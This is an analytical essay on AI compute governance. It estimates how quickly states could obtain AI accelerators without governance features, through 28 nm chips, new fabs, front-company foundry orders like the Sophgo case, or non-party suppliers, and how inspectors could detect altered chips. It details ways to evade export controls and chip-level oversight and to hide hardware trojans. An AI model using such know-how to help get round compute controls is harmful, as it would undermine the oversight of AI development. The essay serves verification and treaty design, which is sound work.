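None of these 28 nm chips needs HBM or advanced packaging, the two bottlenecks that hold back Huawei, but their memory still has to be fast enough. The first TPU used ordinary server memory that delivered 34 gigabytes a second, about 1 per cent of an H100's bandwidth, so 43 TPUs together would have less than half the bandwidth of the H100 they replaced. The M40's graphics memory was more than eight times as fast as the TPU's. A sensible design would use graphics memory too, though the state would probably have to import it.

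Connecting the chips is harder. During training, they have to exchange updates to the model repeatedly. An M40 sends data to its neighbours at about 16 gigabytes a second in each direction, while an H100 can send 450. Splitting the same work among 43 times as many chips also requires more exchanges, and more of the chips sit idle during each one. If the chips averaged 20 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40, the state would need 276,000 of them.

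Breakdowns would cause further delays. If each chip fails once in five years, a cluster of 3,200 H100s has a failure about every 14 hours, while a cluster of 138,000 chips has one about every 19 minutes. Engineers can design around this with spare chips and frequent backups, but the software would be difficult to build for a state that had never run a large cluster.

However, a state willing to train for a year instead of 90 days needs only a quarter as many chips.

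### Russia, India and the limits that matter

Russia could not follow this route at home today. Mikron, its largest chipmaker, produces mainly at 90 nm and above. TSMC made the country's best-known 28 nm processors, Baikal and Elbrus, but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A circuit needs roughly ten times as much area at 90 nm as at 28 nm, so Russia would need about 11,000 wafers instead of the 1,080 in the table, or about 25,000 of the smaller 200 mm wafers that Mikron uses. The chips would also run more slowly and use several times as much power.

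India is closer. Tata Electronics is building a fab at Dholera in Gujarat with technology from Powerchip, a Taiwanese company. The fab is meant to start making chips at 28 nm and older nodes around the end of 2026, and eventually to process 50,000 wafers a month. At that rate, 1,080 wafers would be less than a day's production. India also has many chip designers, most of whom work for foreign companies. But a new fab takes time to reach good yields, and Powerchip could withdraw its help, as UMC did from Fujian Jinhua. Until the fab works, India's own production will remain at much older nodes.

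Germany and Singapore already have 28 nm-class lines, but American and Taiwanese companies own most of them. The German and Singaporean governments would face the same difficulty as the United States with TSMC's Arizona fab.

All of these states would first have to design the accelerator. Google took about 15 months from starting its first TPU project to running the chip in its data centres, and it had an experienced team, a willing fab and a simple chip. For a state without those advantages, the usual 18 months or more is a better guess. The number of chips the state would then need depends on the treaty. The estimates below use the hypothetical 16-bit chip and allow the same proportion of extra power for servers and cooling as an H100 data centre.

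| Limit | 28 nm chips | Wafers | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents outside monitoring | 690 | 6 | 0.07 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 13,800 | 110 | 1.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 138,000 | 1,080 | 15 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 13.8 million | 108,000 | 1,500 MW |

The trailing-edge route is practical at 10²⁴ FLOP for any state with a working 28 nm fab and a competent design team. The chips would fit in an ordinary data centre, and making the wafers would take only a few hours of the fab's monthly capacity. The route is possible but unattractive at 10²⁵ FLOP, since the state would have to build and operate an enormous cluster of weak chips to match four lots of H100 wafers. It makes no sense at 10²⁷ FLOP, because the state would need 1.5 gigawatts of electricity and nearly 14 million working chips to be about as well equipped as Huawei's customers will be after a few months of normal deliveries.

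The performance gap narrows quickly at nodes between 28 nm and 7 nm. Google's third TPU, a 16 nm chip from 2018, does 123 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so about 26,000 of them would match 3,200 H100s. But it needs HBM, so a state making a chip like this would again depend on a few suppliers.

China has more to gain from older nodes than India or Russia. It has large 28 nm fabs, experienced designers and its own memory makers, so it could make chips without governance features on older lines while inspectors watched its 7 nm lines. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would be slow and wasteful, but under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would also have to monitor fabs that mostly make chips for cars and household appliances.

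## States without fabrication of their own

A state with money but no fab can build one, order chips from a foreign foundry (a company that makes chips to its customers' designs), or get them from an ally that makes them. Buying an existing chipmaker is a poor substitute. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns about four-fifths of GlobalFoundries, but the company's fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, outside Emirati jurisdiction. GlobalFoundries also stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018.

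### Building a fab

The dates and budgets in the table come from the companies' own announcements.

| Fab | Process | Construction began | Volume production | Announced cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first fab in Arizona | 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | $12 billion at first, later part of $65 billion for three fabs |
| TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan | 12–28 nm | April 2022 | December 2024 | $8.6 billion |
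| Rapidus in Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | September 2023 | Planned for 2027 | About ¥5 trillion ($33 billion) or more |
| Tata and Powerchip in Dholera, India | 28 nm and above | March 2024 | Planned to start around the end of 2026 | ₹910 billion ($11 billion) |
| TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, Germany | 12–28 nm | August 2024 | Planned for late 2027 | Over €10 billion |

Building a fab and installing its equipment take about three to four years once negotiations are finished. TSMC's Arizona fab took four and a half years from its announcement in May 2020. In 2023 the company blamed delays on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. A Gulf state would have to bring in most of the workforce for a fab from abroad.

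Even when all its machines work, a fab may produce very few usable chips until engineers have tuned hundreds of steps to reduce defects. TSMC got through this stage quickly in Arizona because it copied a process it already ran in Taiwan. Companies developing their own process can be delayed by years. Intel expected its 10 nm process in about 2016 but reached high volume only in 2019. SMIC started in 2000 and could buy foreign equipment for most of the next two decades, but it did not make 14 nm chips in volume until late 2019. Its first 7 nm chips came in 2021.

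The yield formula used for Huawei's chips, Y = e^(−D × A), gives an idea of what a new fab could make in the meantime.

| Defects per cm² | Flawless H100-sized dies per wafer | Flawless 100 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, a mature line | 28 | 579 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 474 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 388 |
| 1.0, an immature line | 0.02 | 235 |

With one defect per square centimetre, the fab would process more than 50 wafers for each flawless H100-sized die. The state could use some flawed dies by disabling their faulty blocks, but it would do much better with small dies. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, one wafer would yield 388 small dies, which together have as much silicon as 48 H100 dies. The state would have to connect eight times as many dies and would lose some performance. A government that doesn't need a profit could therefore start using a fab years before a commercial owner would.

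Lithography determines which processes the fab can run. EUV machines cost around $200 million each, and exporting one requires a Dutch licence. If ASML and the Dutch government agree, EUV adds little time, because the machines can arrive while the building goes up. One machine would be enough for a small fab. ASML estimated in 2018 that a machine could make 45,000 single-layer exposures a month, enough to print 14 layers on about 3,200 wafers. If ASML or the Dutch government refuses, the best the state can hope for is 7 nm with DUV, after years of learning.

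A state that was denied EUV machines would not get them by inviting a foreign chipmaker to own the fab. The United States does not allow EUV machines containing American technology into China, even for TSMC's and Samsung's fabs there, according to a Tom's Hardware report reposted by SoylentNews.

Older equipment is easier to get through a third country. American officials say Applied Materials sent about $126 million of chipmaking equipment through South Korea to SMIC and its subsidiaries between November 2020 and July 2022. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that the company had apparently decided that final assembly in South Korea took the machines outside American rules. Applied Materials agreed to a penalty of $252.5 million in February 2026, more than three years after the last shipment. The equipment would have helped an existing fab expand, but it was worth only about 1.5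 per cent of the cost of the Kumamoto fab.

### Ordering from a foreign foundry

A state that orders chips avoids spending years building a fab. It then faces roughly the same lead times as a state that has one, which are six to 13 months if it can adapt a working design and 18 to 46 months or more for a new accelerator.

A state without its own fabrication needs a foreign foundry's consent to make AI chips without governance features and, increasingly, Washington's. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required a licence before a foundry can deliver advanced accelerator chips for a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Washington approves designers one at a time. To count as authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, most of them American allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the headquarters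 rule excludes designers based in Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

These rules limit who gets computing power and don't cover governance features. But a foundry in a country that had joined an AI agreement would probably have to require the features too. A state that wanted chips without them would then have to hide who the customer was or what the chip was for.

### Sophgo and Huawei

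The best-documented example of such an order involves Huawei, which the United States has barred from buying advanced chips since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators. In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), valued the wafers at about $500 million. He called Sophgo a front company that ordered the dies as if they were for its own products.

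Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki attributes an estimate of 2.9 million to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.

Both figures are consistent with the order's value of $500 million. If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000, Sophgo bought about 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies of 665 mm², for a total of about 4 million dies. To match the two figures, 50 to 72 per cent of the dies would have had to work, which is a normal yield for TSMC. The order was easy to overlook because it was only about 0.3 per cent of TSMC's revenue over those two years.

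Each 910C has two of these dies and does about 80 per cent as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. If packaging ruined a fifth of the accelerators, the dies would provide the equivalent of roughly 640,000 to 930,000 H100s, more than the 320,000 needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run.

The dies came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found one that TSMC had made. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC then informed the American and Taiwanese governments. TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose chips matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo, an affiliate of the mining-machine maker Bitmain, said it had never done business with Huawei, and Reuters could not establish how the die had reached Huawei, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The match is strong evidence that Sophgo's order supplied Huawei, but it doesn't prove who at Sophgo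 knew.

TSMC had therefore been making the dies for between 10 and 21 months before anyone outside noticed. At a steady rate, it would have made enough for 320,000 H100-equivalents by about the middle of that period, or earlier. Stopping the shipments did not recover any of the dies already shipped.

TechInsights could find the die because it had a Huawei accelerator to take apart. Huawei sells Ascend chips commercially. A state that kept all its chips in a guarded data centre would leave outside laboratories with no chip to take apart, so detection may take longer than the ten to 21 months.

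Huawei also had to arrange memory and packaging separately. It had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to the same think tank's report, as summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). A state without Huawei's experience or access to Chinese packaging plants would have found memory and packaging much harder to arrange.

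### The rules that followed

In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, and changed what it expected of foundries. Until then, a foundry could largely rely on what the customer said about a chip. Under the new rule, it had to presume that an advanced logic chip made at 16 nm or below was a restricted accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) lists three ways around the licence requirement:

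- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

A Chinese designer that had its dies packaged in China would have failed all three tests.

The foundry rule's licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export controls that the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had left the foundry rule without force. Moolenaar thought its legal status was ambiguous and said that foundries had continued to comply, as far as his committee knew.

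TSMC was still checking some Chinese designs against the performance limits. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC could accept designs it found the controls did not cover, and that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to its 7 nm process until November 2026.

The November rule restored the licence requirement and removed the two routes based on transistor counts for designers located in China and many other countries, or with owners there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a licence. It now also examines parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

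Punishment has been slower. The Dutch site Tweakers relayed a *Reuters* report that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. In August 2026, nearly two years after the discovery, Moolenaar still described the fine as potential.

### What a foundry can see in a design file

A customer sends the foundry a layout file that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry's software checks whether the fab can print them. An engineer who studied the file could measure the die, estimate the number of transistors, and recognise large repeating blocks of memory or multipliers. The engineer could also recognise the distinctive circuits that connect a die to HBM.

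A foundry's engineers may not be free to analyse a customer's design file, because contracts can prohibit it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau adds that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Speed depends partly on clock frequency and on how many dies the customer puts in a package, and another company may do the packaging. An earlier warning threshold of 50 billion transistors was inadequate because smaller chips could also exceed the performance limit. The bureau therefore relied on the process node, which the foundry always knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry can confirm with the packager.

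Neither number shows whether a governance feature works. A foundry could notice that the feature's circuit was missing if the agreement gave it the approved layout and the right to compare designs against it. However, an inert feature would pass that comparison, and so would a bypass already in the approved design.

The Sophgo case therefore gives little reason to fault TSMC's engineers. A design team with a plausible business could order accelerator dies from a foundry that followed the rules, and the foundry had no strong reason to investigate. Ownership checks and a presumption of guilt make this much harder today, but they also move the risk to designers that governments already trust. The original American list of approved designers includes Nokia of Finland and NXP of the Netherlands, so a state can have a trusted designer at home without a leading-edge fab.

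The gap is larger at older nodes. TSMC still lets affected Chinese customers order 28 nm and 40 nm chips as long as they use no HBM or advanced packaging. The hypothetical 28 nm training chip described earlier needs neither. Under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, a state would need about 110 wafers of these chips, which would cost $330,000 at $3,000 per wafer, plus the masks. It could order them in its own name and describe them as image-processing chips. A treaty with a limit that low would need foundry checks at nodes that export controls mostly don't cover.

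### A supplier outside the agreement

One country with a fab that stays outside an agreement can supply many states inside it. Its factories break no promise by making chips without governance features, and they are already running when a client decides to cheat. The client therefore skips almost the whole lead time. Apart from shipping and installation, its breakout time is

T = N ÷ (s × R)

where R is the supplier's monthly output in H100-equivalents and s is the share that the client receives. The table uses 73,000 a month, China's estimated rate for 2026, as an example.

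| Client's share | 3,200 H100-equivalents | 320,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.4 months | 37 years |
| 10 per cent | 13 days | 44 months |
| 50 per cent | 3 days | 9 months |

Ten clients that each received 1 per cent of a supplier's output could all have enough chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run within five months, and the supplier would keep the other 90 per cent. Equipping even one client for a 10²⁷ FLOP run would be a real sacrifice for a supplier that is itself short of chips, as China is. A single non-party therefore undermines a low compute limit for every state it is willing to supply, but undermines a high limit only for a close ally.

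Pakistan played a similar role in nuclear proliferation. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having produced any weapons material, partly because centrifuges are difficult to assemble and run. AI chips arrive ready to use, so other states would have less time to act.

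A supplier could rent out computing time on its chips instead of exporting them. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American accelerators spent several years renting time on them in South-East Asian data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. A state bound by an agreement could rent from a non-party in the same way, and inspectors on its territory would find no forbidden hardware. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route for China. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H100s. A non-party with its own chips could ignore such a limit.

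Parties can ban imports from the non-party and refuse to sell it equipment and memory. Until those measures work, parties should assume a lead time of weeks for any state that the non-party might supply, even one without chip designers.

### How long each option takes

The ranges below are estimates. Those for foundry orders assume that the state can get HBM and packaging, and that 320,000 H100-equivalents arrive at the pace of TSMC's deliveries to Sophgo. At that pace, delivery would take three to 11 months.

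| Option | 3,200 H100-equivalents | 320,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm fab with a foreign partner | 3–5 years | Impractical |
| Leading-edge fab run by a cooperative foreign company | 4–6 years | 4–6 years |
| Advanced fab without foreign expertise | 10–20 years, if ever | 10–20 years, if ever |
| Foreign foundry, existing design | 6–13 months | 9–24 months |
| Foreign foundry, new design | 18–46 months or more | 21–57 months or more |
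| Non-party's current output | Weeks to 5 months | 9 months to 4 years or more |

Producing its own AI chips makes sense for a state without a fab only if it wants a chip industry anyway. Most such states would find it quicker to divert existing accelerators or defeat their governance features, because this requires no chip design, memory or packaging. Some of these states host many accelerators. The first 200 MW phase of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI-backed data centre in Abu Dhabi that was due to open in 2026, would hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of power needs.

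Suppose engineers took a year to find a way past the governance feature, and technicians then needed ten hours for each chip. Fifty technicians could unlock 3,200 chips in four months, for a total of 16 months. A new design ordered from a foundry would take at least 18 months. Unlocking 320,000 chips in the same four months would take 5,000 technicians, so the advantage of unlocking depends heavily on how many chips the state needs.

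Diverting chips made before the agreement would avoid the work of defeating governance features, since those chips have none. Nobody knows how many are available. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* repeats an anonymous claim that smugglers have diverted 1.5 million Nvidia accelerators. Even a tenth of that number would be enough for more than forty separate training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

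## Checking that a finished chip matches the approved design

A conformance check compares a finished chip with the design that the parties approved. It cannot find chips that a state never presents to inspectors. It is also hard to do well, because an H100-class die has about 80 billion transistors and changing a few of them could matter.

Inspectors can do much of the checking before production, since every die made from one mask set has the same circuit, but they have to test fuses and keys on finished units. No single check reliably detects absent, inert and bypassed features alike.

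| Check | Absent feature | Inert feature | Bypassed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing code, layout and masks | Finds it | Misses missing keys and firmware | Finds changes made after approval |
| Functional tests | Find it | Find it in the units tested | Usually miss it |
| Power and timing measurements | Find a large missing circuit | May find it | Find only large changes |
| Infrared images | Find a large missing circuit | Miss it | Miss it |
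| Electron-microscope images | Find it | Usually miss it | Find most changes to the circuit, but not all |
| X-ray images | Find it in the area imaged | Usually miss it | Find changes in the area imaged |

### Agreeing on a design

The quickest way to get an approved design is to adopt an existing security module. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial modules to fall short because their designers planned for attackers weaker than a state and worked to tight release dates, and because most buyers cannot judge a chip's security. A module may also be so closely tied to one company's processors that other manufacturers could not copy it.

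Open-source projects avoid most of these problems. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security processors, and Nvidia was one of Caliptra's founders. Another project, seL4, is the core of an operating system and has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could use such work directly. These projects have little money, but governments could easily fund them.

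Joint design by rival states takes longer and is most useful for the enclosure. Experts can verify firmware and small-processor logic that someone else wrote, but they have no comparable way to verify physical defences. The states could therefore use an existing logic design and develop the enclosure together.

If each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor instead, it could also supply its own enclosure, one inside the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie think the parties could bear an increase in security costs from, for example, 5 to 10 per cent. Inspectors would have to check two designs instead of one, but each bloc would need less certainty about the other's design.

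In a cheaper version, each bloc makes the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, because it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have each bloc supply the other's guarantee processors, because the bloc that designed them could plant a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

### From code to masks

Design software turns a circuit's code into a list of logic gates, then turns that list into a layout. Chip designers already check both conversions. An equivalence checker proves mathematically that the gates compute the same function as the code. A second program identifies the transistors and wires formed by the shapes in the layout and compares them with the list of gates.

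Inspectors could run these checks on the file sent to the fab, preferably with tools from more than one vendor. They would immediately see if the governance feature was missing, and they would find any change made to the circuit since approval. But the checks would not cover keys, which are added later, and the fab could still make chips from a different file.

To close that gap, inspectors can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and check it again when the file reaches the mask maker. Masks are easier to inspect than chips because their patterns are usually four times as wide as the ones on the wafer, and mask makers already scan each mask for defects by comparing it with the design data.

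The shapes on a mask differ from those in the layout because mask makers distort them so that they print correctly. To confirm that a distorted pattern would print the approved one, inspectors would need simulation software and details of the fab's process, which fabs guard closely. After the inspection, the parties could number the masks, keep them under seal and log every use, cleaning and repair.

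Aarne and Petrie also suggest that factories making guarantee processors have some of their equipment locked to the approved design. A locked machine could make another design only after a representative of the international body had authorised it. Lithography machines would suit this kind of lock because they load a particular mask for each layer. No company is known to have built a lock for this purpose.

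A lock of this kind suits a factory that makes one product. TSMC prints designs for hundreds of customers on shared machines, so inspectors there would have to authorise every change of mask. Yet a lock would be most useful on these shared lines, because a state could use them to print accelerators from old masks that lack the feature. One compromise would be to reserve certain lithography machines for accelerators and lock only those, but inspectors would then have to make sure that the other machines printed no accelerators.

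Locks on lithography machines also don't cover the other production steps, so Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, background checks on staff and at least one resident observer from each bloc. Employees may notice things that observers miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production.

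Designers can make a layout harder for a fab to alter, but finished chips still need to be inspected. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports an exercise at 7 nm with 23 chip designers, in which even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Tests that leave the chip working

Functional tests are cheap enough to run on every chip. The inspector sends the chip a random challenge and checks the signature on the reply against the published list of keys. The inspector also lets a licence expire and confirms that the chip stops. Aarne and Petrie suggest that someone other than the manufacturer run these tests, and that chips from each production line go to randomly chosen testing facilities so that nobody can steer a bad batch to a corrupt facility.

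Testers would examine a small sample of the chips for longer. They would feed these chips large numbers of odd or malformed inputs, a method called fuzzing, and try to open some enclosures to see whether the chips disabled themselves.

A chip with a bypass may pass all of these tests, because nobody can try every input. A single 128-bit number has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to get through them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, therefore recommend functional testing as a complement to physical inspection and not as a replacement. (A hardware trojan is a hidden, harmful change to a chip's circuit.)

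Power and timing measurements can show changes that a functional test does not trigger. Extra circuits draw current and can slow signals down, and missing circuits have the opposite effect. The inspector compares the readings with those from chips known to be good. However, unaltered chips also differ slightly from one another, and a small change can't be distinguished from that variation.

According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements typically detect a change only if it is no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. For an H100, the smallest detectable change would be 8 million to 80 million transistors. The security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch have about 400 million transistors in total, so a chip that lacked all of them should be detectable. A single block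 has about 40,000, which is 200 times fewer than the low end of that range. The rule of thumb is older than the H100, so these figures are rough.

Extra circuits that watch for tampering do not solve the problem. *Two Countermeasures* points out that someone could alter those circuits during manufacture as well.

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an infrared camera can photograph a circuit through the back of the die without destroying the chip. At a wavelength of about a micrometre, the camera can show large structures but not individual transistors. At the H100's density, one of Petrie's blocks would be about 20 micrometres square, which is big enough to appear as a patch but might not be distinguishable from the surrounding logic. Infrared is therefore best for checking quickly that no large component is missing.

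### The 2023 experiment with electron microscopes

A laboratory normally has to destroy a chip to see its individual gates. A scanning electron microscope can resolve details a few nanometres across, but only at the surface. Technicians can remove the layers one by one from the front and photograph each, or grind away the silicon from the back until the transistor layer appears. The second method is cheaper because it needs only one set of images.

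Software then compares the images with the layout. The comparison is easier because designers build most logic from standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple function. A fab's library has a few hundred types of cell, and a chip repeats them many times. The software checks whether the cell at each position is the type the layout specifies.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues tested how well this works on four real chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. One team altered the layout files so that they no longer matched the chips, and the other looked for the mismatches in images taken from the back of the chips. Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a new method. The table gives both sets of results for the six cells replaced in each layout.

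| Node | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method represents each cell by the positions of its vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright spots. It builds a model of every cell type from 50 examples and flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better than the one in the layout. Analyzing the 28 nm chip took about a day on a laptop, including two to four hours of an analyst's work.

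The method is not always better than the older one, which compares whole images. At 65 nm, the newer method mistook bright flaws in the images for vias, while the older one had few false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together. They also write that their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their counts show a reduction on only two.

Six changes per chip is a small test. A method that misses 39 per cent of changes would still find all six about one time in 20. Finding all 24 changes across the four chips is much better evidence, but it is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12 per cent.

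The replaced cells were also easier to spot because the 2023 team did not pick cells that looked alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared the cells in each library and found pairs that had different functions but were almost or completely indistinguishable in the images. By their measure, five pairs were identical at 28 nm, one at 40 nm, one at 90 nm and none at 65 nm. Their own software often could not distinguish between the cells in most of these pairs.

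Cells were more alike at 28 nm, where their average similarity was 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical, than at the three older nodes, where it was 0.35 to 0.37. A sharper microscope would not help much in telling cells apart if they have the same pattern. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse at more advanced nodes, though they had data from only one 28 nm library.

Designers can avoid this problem by not using the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm. No cell in the approved layout then has an identical counterpart, so any replacement should be visible. Dorschel and colleagues found that avoiding these cells has almost no effect on the chip's size or speed. An agreement could make leaving them out a condition for approving a design, at least for the governance feature.

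### The dispute over doping

Fabs add impurities to silicon to control how it conducts, a process called doping. In 2013, Becker and colleagues argued in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that changing only the doping could alter what a circuit does without changing its visible shape. If so, a chip could match its layout in ordinary images and still not work as designed.

Sugawara and colleagues replied a year later in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showing that an electron microscope can reveal differences in doping with a suitable technique. Both papers can be right, because the first is about routine inspection and the second is about what a laboratory can do with more effort.

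The disagreement since then has mostly been about cost. In 2015, *Two Countermeasures* acknowledged that inspectors could find such changes in theory, but said that doing so would be extremely difficult for large designs made with the latest technology. It cited an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues still expected doping-sensitive images of an entire die to be expensive and hard to produce.

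Inspectors could use the expensive method only where it matters most. Petrie's security blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. If those areas cost 16 times as much to image as the same area of a metal layer, imaging them would cost about 8 per cent as much as imaging one whole metal layer. That would show whether the blocks were sound, but it would not cover the circuits around them.

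### X-rays and chips at 7 nm

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show its wiring in three dimensions without anyone removing layers. No lens can focus them finely enough to see transistors, so researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in tiny overlapping steps and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each position. A computer then calculates what structure would have produced those patterns.

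The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports X-ray images of a sample from a commercial 7 nm-class chip. The images have a resolution of 4 nm, compared with 15 nm in 2017, and show individual transistors. The team corrected for a slight wobble in its beam by taking many short exposures and sorting them by the beam's position. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) presents the method as a way to ensure that a chip meets its specifications and that nobody has altered it. In an earlier test, researchers deliberately corrupted a small part of a layout file, and software found the mismatch between the file and the X-ray data.

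The sample, however, was less than 5 micrometres across, and the team had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. An H100 die has about 41 million times the sample's area. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They hope to speed them up by making use of chips' flat layers.

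A variant called laminography does not require cutting out a sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The operator can scan a wide area first and then zoom in. All of these results come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, so an inspection agency could not easily buy one and install it at a fab.

Laboratory machines exist but are much less capable. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), a team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours. An older detector had needed 240 hours for the same region, and the team thinks the new one could have imaged it in under two. At two hours per region, one machine would take about 1,500 years to image an H100, assuming the chip's transistors and wiring form a layer 10 micrometres thick. The images would also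 have to be much sharper than those needed for a 130 nm chip.

More recent work has not closed the gap. *BeST* (2026) advanced imaging with a new reconstruction method, using three-dimensional pixels 8.8 nm wide, but tested it on an older chip, a 40 nm microcontroller. Laboratories can see features on the newest chips, as cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030 showed, but those cross-sections examined only a few places to identify the manufacturing process.

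No one seems to have published a test of how many planted changes inspectors can find in a chip at 7 nm or below. The smallest node with a measured detection rate is 28 nm, where the 2023 method missed half the replaced cells. We can therefore only guess whether inspectors could verify a whole modern accelerator.

Both methods found all the replaced cells in chips made at 40 nm or above, which is a good argument for putting the governance feature on a separate chip. A processor that only checks licences and signs reports could be made at those sizes. A guarantee processor that has to handle all the accelerator's data may need a newer process, and inspectors would then lose much of that advantage.

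If the feature has to be on the accelerator die, inspectors can concentrate on that die. About 20 X-ray samples of the size used for the 4 nm record would cover one of Petrie's blocks. Each die has thousands of blocks, so inspectors could pick a few at random and check them thoroughly.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an inspector selects each finished chip with probability p, and n of the chips are bad. A single bad chip escapes selection with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one ends up in the sample is therefore

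P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in 1,000. At that rate, an inspector has a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 bad chips. (Their footnote wrongly calls this the probability that none is selected, but the figure and their conclusion are correct.) With 3,200 bad chips, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, the chance is 96 per cent.

Selecting a bad chip is not the same as recognising it. If an examination recognises a bad chip with probability d, the formula becomes

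P = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

The table uses p = 1/1000. The middle column corresponds to the 2023 result at 28 nm, where the team found half the replaced cells.

| Bad chips | Perfect examination | Finds half | Finds one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 27% | 15% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 3,200 | 96% | 80% | 27% |
| 320,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

These figures are too optimistic if all the bad chips come from the same altered masks. They then share the same change, and a method that cannot see it in one chip will probably not see it in the next. In the extreme case, the method either recognises the change every time or never does, and the chance of finding it is

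P = d × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With d = 0.5 and 3,200 bad chips, this gives 48 per cent instead of 80 per cent, and the chance never rises above 50 per cent however many chips the inspector examines. A second method that fails in different ways would help more than a larger sample, which is another reason to combine the two kinds of image analysis that Dorschel and colleagues compared.

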